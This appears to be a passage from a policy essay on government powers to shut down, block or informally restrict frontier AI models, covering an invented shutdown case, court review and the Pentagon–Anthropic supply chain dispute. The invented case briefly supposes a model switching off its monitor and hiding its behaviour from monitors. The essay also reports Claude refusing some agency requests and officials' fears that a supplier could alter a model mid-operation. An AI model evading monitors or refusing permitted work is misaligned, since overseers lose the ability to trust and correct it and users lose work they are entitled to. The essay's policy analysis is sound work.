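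Under the short impact assessment, the block is the better option. The shutdown costs $1.2 billion more than the block and prevents another $3 billion of the possible loss, so it is better only if the chance of an incident is above 40%, twice the highest estimate. The block is worth its cost if the chance is at least 2%. A court applying precautionary review would therefore uphold a shutdown that the government's economists would not recommend.

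### Day 30

During the month, the company gives outside testers its records of 300,000 autonomous tasks that customers ran before the order. The testers find no unexplained gaps in the monitoring. If the model had switched off its monitor in 10% of real tasks, the records would contain about 30,000 gaps, so the more alarming explanation is wrong.

The model could still have a rarer fault. When testers see no failures in a large number of tasks, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three divided by that number, which in this case is one in 100,000. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to ten times a day. The experts lower their estimate of the probability of a serious incident in the next month to between 0.5% and 5%.

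The testers also try 2,000 times to get the model past the block, and fail every time. The experts now think the block very likely prevents at least 90% of the loss, the share a shutdown would prevent. One reason is that customers who can still ask the model questions have less reason to switch to a rival.

The complete shutdown now fails precautionary review too, because it is manifestly unnecessary. Its costs also exceed its benefits under every credible estimate. The government replaces it with the block.

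The three tests give different results for the block. Its break-even probability is now about 1.7%, which is within the range of the experts' estimates, so the impact assessment is inconclusive. The block probably fails ordinary proportionality review, because the government cannot show that a milder measure, such as having a person approve each risky action, would work less well. Under precautionary review, the block can continue.

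### Day 180

After six months, the block is still in force. The company has retrained the model, and outside testers have watched volunteers use the new version without the block for a month. The experts estimate the monthly chance of a serious incident at 0.1% to 0.5%.

The block now fails both kinds of proportionality review, because it very likely does more harm than good, and the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent is far below the break-even level. But that harm will always remain possible, so the block still meets a low evidence threshold. A law with only such a threshold would let the government keep the block indefinitely.

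| | Shutdown, day 1 | Shutdown, day 30 | Block, day 30 | Block, day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low evidence threshold | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Ordinary proportionality | Probably falls | Falls | Probably falls | Falls |
| Precautionary review | Stands | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| Impact assessment | Worse than the block | Not worth its cost | No clear answer | Not worth its cost |

The shutdown and the block have now cost customers a total of $3 billion. Given what officials knew on the evening of the first day, a block would have been easier to defend than a complete shutdown. But neither the cost nor the quiet six months shows that they were wrong to act that day.

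Under one American bill, the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would have expired on day 45 and a final one on day 135 if the Secretary had used the full periods, so keeping the block until day 180 would have required two written findings. Under another, the AI Kill Switch Act, if it covered tests at all, the company would have had to go to court by day 60, about four months before the best evidence in its favour existed.

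### Who holds the evidence

The result on day 30 depended on the company's records. If the company had kept them secret, the outside experts would have known little more than on the first day. Under ordinary proportionality, doubt counts against the government, so the company could then defeat the order by withholding the evidence that might justify it. Precautionary review has the opposite flaw, as in the example of the closed chemical plant. The government could prolong the order by never asking for the records.

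A fair rule would resolve doubt against whichever side could have removed it. A shutdown order should stay in force if the company refuses testers access, and lapse if the company offers its records and officials leave them unread for a month. A judge can apply this rule by checking who asked for what and when, without understanding how the model works.

Both House bills give officials some means of getting the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary demand documents and testimony and, after a company carries out an order, inspect its premises. It would also require the company to preserve the model and its activity data. However, it would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and security but makes it harder for journalists and independent scientists to find out whether an order was justified. Giving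 a few cleared outside experts access would address most of that concern.

Even with full access, a clean set of records is weaker evidence than it looks if the model hides its behaviour from monitors. The testers in the invented case therefore looked for gaps in the monitoring instead of relying on what the monitor had recorded.

### What a shutdown costs the people who use the model

A shutdown is technically easy to reverse, since the company keeps the model and can switch it back on, but the effects on people who depend on it may be permanent. A small firm that runs its customer service on the model could lose its customers in a week. A hospital that uses the model to sort referrals may have to postpone appointments, and a security team may lose the tool it uses to find weaknesses before attackers do. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the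 question of how businesses would keep operating.

A narrow order can also have wide effects. IAPP's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* describes an order of 12 June 2026, in which the Department of Commerce told a leading developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Someone had reported a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer disputed the danger and challenged the order, but cut off all its customers in the meantime to be sure of complying. Anyone assessing such an order therefore has to consider what the company can do in practice, because it may have no reliable way of telling which users are foreign.

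The AI Kill Switch Act takes some account of users. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider gradual steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An affected company must tell its users about an order where practicable, but only the company can ask for reconsideration or go to court under the bill. A hospital that uses the model would therefore depend on the company to challenge the order, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not do so.

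Preparation could greatly reduce the harm from a shutdown. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that draws on China's emergency management system, likens its approach more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. Shutdown powers are more like fire escapes, but they also need preparation. If hospitals had to keep a second model or a manual procedure ready, the loss from a shutdown might fall by half, which would also halve the break-even probability. Officials could then act on weaker evidence without doing more harm than good. Developers could also practise partial shutdowns, so that they could block one dangerous function without switching off the whole system.

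Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no order can recall it, because users can keep running their copies. Shutting down the developer's own service would not remove the danger, and the shutdown might fail the suitability step even under precautionary review.

### Nonprofits ask a court to halt development

In all these proposals, a government restricts a company and a court may review the decision. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to impose the restriction itself. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. They filed in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices, and relied partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders. The case was at an early stage in December.

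This reverses the usual positions, because the nonprofits have to produce the evidence of danger and doubt favours the companies. Precautionary review cannot help the nonprofits, because it governs when a court should accept a government's decision, and here no government has made one. The usual reasons for judicial deference, expertise and democratic accountability, also count against a freeze here.

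The leaders' warnings make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as a fantasy. But a general statement that AI could be catastrophic is much weaker than evidence about a particular model. Such a statement may show that the threat is plausible, but it does little to show that freezing five companies would reduce it, since developers in other countries could continue. A court would also ask why a milder measure, such as compulsory outside testing, would not be enough.

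The nonprofits face legal obstacles before a judge considers any of this. The California statute lets private claimants sue only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organisations to meet by holding that money spent responding to a threat to their mission can count as a loss. Judges may still decline such a claim if granting it would mean doing a regulator's work or deciding complex economic policy.

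A freeze would at least let existing customers keep using the models they have. Its main drawback would be delaying future benefits, such as new medicines, which nobody can estimate well. The suit may be more useful for the evidence it uncovers than for any freeze. If it survives the companies' first objections, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and legislators could learn from the results even if the judge refuses to halt anything.

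## Government discretion over AI companies

A company can challenge a shutdown order in court, but governments can also control AI developers without issuing an order, declaring an emergency or publishing a rule. A government can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, or label the company a security risk, which may frighten off other customers. An official can also ask a developer to postpone a release, and the developer may agree because it fears harsher action.

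| Method | What a court can examine | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The choice of supplier, usually with much deference | Public comment and an impact assessment |
| Security designation | A written finding and the evidence behind it | An impact assessment, and sometimes a hearing beforehand |
| Informal approval of releases | Often nothing | A decision, reasons and a record |

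Informal approval is the hardest kind for courts to review. If a company agrees to wait before releasing a model, a judge has no order to annul, and officials never have to explain why a milder measure would not have worked. The company could sue over the pressure, but it would have to prove what officials said by phone, and it would risk losing the goodwill it will need from them for its next model.

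### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's AI model Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

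According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

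Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

The government mainly argued that armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Officials also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute accepted in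 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute has its own route for review. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military supplies during a war. They compared the harm of wrongly suspending the designation with the harm of wrongly leaving it in place, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court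 did with the pandemic curfew.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had applied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary" beyond its scope. Anthropic had shown that it could not access or alter Claude once the Pentagon installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The refusals at the disease-control agency came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem.

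In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit instead sided with the Pentagon on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's decision because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these had blocked government tasks more than once, and the argument over the military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would do what they needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to respond.

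The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The statute in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", not just by an adversary, and that case concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain. The California case also included the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business. A refusal to buy Claude for a weapons system is much easier to defend than an order barring a contractor from using it to answer customers' emails.

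The two courts do disagree about motive. Katsas's explanation is plausible for the narrow exclusion, since an army may reasonably want a supplier that attaches no conditions. It does not explain the wider bans, which did little to protect military systems. The argument from unpredictability is also too broad. Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted with Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that is enough to justify an exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it chose.

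CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the September ruling for widening the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

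The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it. The prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018. Until a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but the wider bans are unlawful.

In the California case, Anthropic also argued that many federal agencies had acted unlawfully by dropping Claude. Judge Lin agreed about the Treasury, the State Department and several others, which had issued clear orders. She rejected the claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision, although they too had begun to comply with the president's order. An agency may therefore be safer from review if it quietly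 stops using a product than if it announces a ban.

### California's procurement order

Governor Gavin Newsom responded four days after the first California ruling. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state departments will receive guidance on how to continue buying from the company. The law firm Alston & Bird read the order as an attempt to shield California's purchasing from federal decisions that the state considers political.

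This gives the company a second opinion from someone who did not negotiate with it, and may let it keep one large customer. But it cannot undo a federal ban, and the word "new" seems to exclude the March designations that prompted it. The reviewer also works for a governor who is a political opponent of the president, so the review may not be neutral.

In his order, Newsom describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets. He asks officials to recommend certifications in which companies would explain their safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content and violations of civil rights. Such certifications may be worthwhile, but a future governor could use vague ones to exclude a company that had annoyed him, which is what California accuses Washington of doing.

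### Approval without a licence

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Participation under the order is voluntary. According to The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the White House insisted that the order did not create mandatory licensing or any other permit.

*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, by the legal scholar Heath in Just Security, describes the procedure under Trump's order. The National Security Agency runs a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattacks and decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer gives the government access 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which everybody else may use the model.

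The administration's reason is that officials need time to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before attackers can use the model to exploit them. It also wanted to avoid heavier regulation, and reportedly cut the period from a planned 90 days to 30 after companies objected. Some secrecy also makes sense, because publishing the exact hacking tasks in the NSA's test might help attackers and would let developers train their models to fail those tasks.

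The order drew criticism from opposite sides. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praised the rejection of formal licensing but expressed concern about officials selecting trusted partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued for mandatory review and said a government test for dangerous abilities would be a good foundation for it.

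In practice the system may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding access to one of its models and told OpenAI to delay releasing another. Leicht also writes that when officials felt left out, they imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 that took it off the market. This appears to be the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, after which a developer cut off all its customers. The export controls were a formal act, but if the other two interventions were only requests, outsiders can do little to check Leicht's account of them.

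By October, Conner (2026) had called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, but the administration had still not published the framework that governs it. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers that do not know the rules cannot tell whether officials are applying them to their rivals.

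A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the US administration for failing to hand over information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The lawsuit is an indirect way to obtain review, because a court that orders the release of records does not decide whether a delay was justified. Officials can also usually withhold classified material. But even a list of dates and companies would help, since it would show whether some developers wait much longer than others.

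### Is informal control a kind of emergency power?

Heath sees the June order as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rule-making and avoids the courts as far as it can. On this account, the government controls something everyone needs, such as access to the newest models, and uses it to reward allies and punish opponents. The largest developers go along because they help write the rules and may gain protection from smaller competitors.

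A secret system can survive even if it is unfair, because neither the officials nor the favoured companies have a reason to expose it. But Heath is mostly describing what the order would allow, and concedes that it may come to nothing. Showing that officials were rewarding allies would require evidence of which companies they had approved, and how fast.

Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, objects instead that fear of an AI catastrophe may lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency has happened. The worry is reasonable because this fear, unlike fear of an epidemic, has no natural end. Each new AI model brings a new danger that somebody can describe as imminent. Taken literally, though, the objection would forbid all precautionary emergency measures, including ones that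 would prevent a disaster.

The events of 2026 only partly support Frazier. Neither the designations nor the June order depended on a declared emergency, so the administration obtained some of the effects of emergency powers without the deadlines and legislative votes that often come with them. This may be worse than a declared emergency for a company that has lost its customers.

Leicht argues that governments will not leave technology as powerful as AI outside their control, and that the security risks are real. Without a suitable law, officials improvise, and developers comply because they fear provoking something harsher. Leicht therefore wants even an imperfect law passed soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, with a large role for independent evaluators. Once the evidence is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they understand it.

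Legislation is the best answer to both critics, although it does not guarantee good behaviour. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under statutes that require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, much like the necessity test. Under the statute in the California case, Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. His finding used standard wording, and he told Congress nothing about alternatives. A judge could see that he had skipped these steps because the law required them, whereas an informal request would have had no required steps to check.

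### How to recognise a pretext

To decide whether national security was the real reason, Judge Lin did not have to calculate the chance that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. She relied mainly on how officials had behaved:

- Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying it the following Monday.
- The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute.
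- On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates.
- The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.
- The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. Other agencies later began using Mythos, the company's newest model.

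Each fact could have an innocent explanation. Officials in a hurry write short memorandums, and they may correct a mistaken claim when they learn more. They might also keep negotiating because a better contract would remove the risk. But the government told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, and a new contract would not have removed that risk. Together, the facts are fairly strong evidence of a pretext, at least for the wider bans.

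### An invented release ban

Suppose a developer publicly accuses the government of misusing AI. A month later, a security agency reports that the developer's new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and officials ban the model's release until further notice.

All four forms of abuse are possible here. The report could be a false pretext if the agency never ran the test, or if older models can do the same thing. Officials would be stretching a genuine finding if they offered to lift the ban in return for letting the police use the model for surveillance, because that would not make power stations safer. They would be prolonging the ban needlessly if they kept it after the company had fixed the fault. The ban could also entrench the president if it ruined a critic shortly before an election and sent the critic's customers to a company that supports the president.

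| Evidence | Points to precaution | Points to pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the test | Before the decision | After the announcement |
| Similar models | Officials delay them too | Officials let a friendly company release one |
| Milder measures | Officials compared them in writing | Nobody considered any |
| Condition for release | A repair of the fault | No condition, or an unrelated concession |
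| Outside testers | Officials let them repeat the test | Officials refuse without a good reason |

How officials treat similar models is probably the most useful evidence of whether a ban is a pretext. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a pretext at 20% before investigating, then learns that officials let a rival release a model that did just as well on the same hacking test. This might happen in 10% of honest bans, perhaps because the rival had better safeguards, but in 60% of pretextual ones. The chance of a pretext then rises to 60% (0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08)).

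If officials also announced the ban before the test, the chance that it is a pretext rises to about 92%, assuming that this happens in 5% of honest bans and 40% of pretextual ones and that the two signs are independent. But when the scores are classified, nobody outside the government can make the comparison. Independent evaluators with security clearance could make it and publish only the result.

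A company's criticism of the government should not protect its dangerous model from a ban. Officials may also have mixed motives, such as a real fear of blackouts and a wish to punish the company. In free-speech cases, American courts deal with mixed motives by asking whether the government would have taken the same action without the criticism, not just whether it could have. If officials had delayed every model with the same score, the ban should stand, even if some of them also wanted to punish the company.

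If the ban fails this test, a court could still delay the effect of its ruling for two weeks to give officials a last chance to produce the test results and explain the rival's release.

### Restricting AI for everyone except the state

A leader may also restrict others' access to a model while keeping it for the government. The June order gives officials access first, and Heath points out that a model might never reach the public if the government and the developer chose to keep it among trusted partners. Leicht adds that a government could use the most advanced AI to monitor other developers and slow them down, which would help it keep its control over AI.

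Whether an exemption for the state is suspicious depends on the danger the ban is meant to prevent. If officials fear that criminals will use a model to attack power stations, it makes sense to let a defensive team use it first to find the stations' weaknesses. But if they fear that the model will escape human control, a government office is not obviously safer than a company's laboratory. Officials who ban the model for that reason and then use it widely themselves either do not believe their own warning or are being reckless. Hegseth's two threats in February were similarly inconsistent, because he proposed to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

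Even an exemption granted in good faith can be abused later. A law could require officials to state in writing which agency may use a restricted model and for what purpose, and to show that statement to opposition legislators and an outside evaluator. The exemption should expire with the ban. From the start, the law should forbid using the model for surveillance of political opponents or for election campaigns, since neither use can reduce the danger that justified the restriction.

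A supplier's contract can also limit what the state does with AI, as Anthropic's two restrictions did. The administration fairly objected that nobody elected the company's executives. The government can also avoid a supplier's limits by switching to a competitor that does not insist on them. Congress could settle the question by passing a law that limits surveillance and autonomous weapons whichever company the Pentagon chooses.
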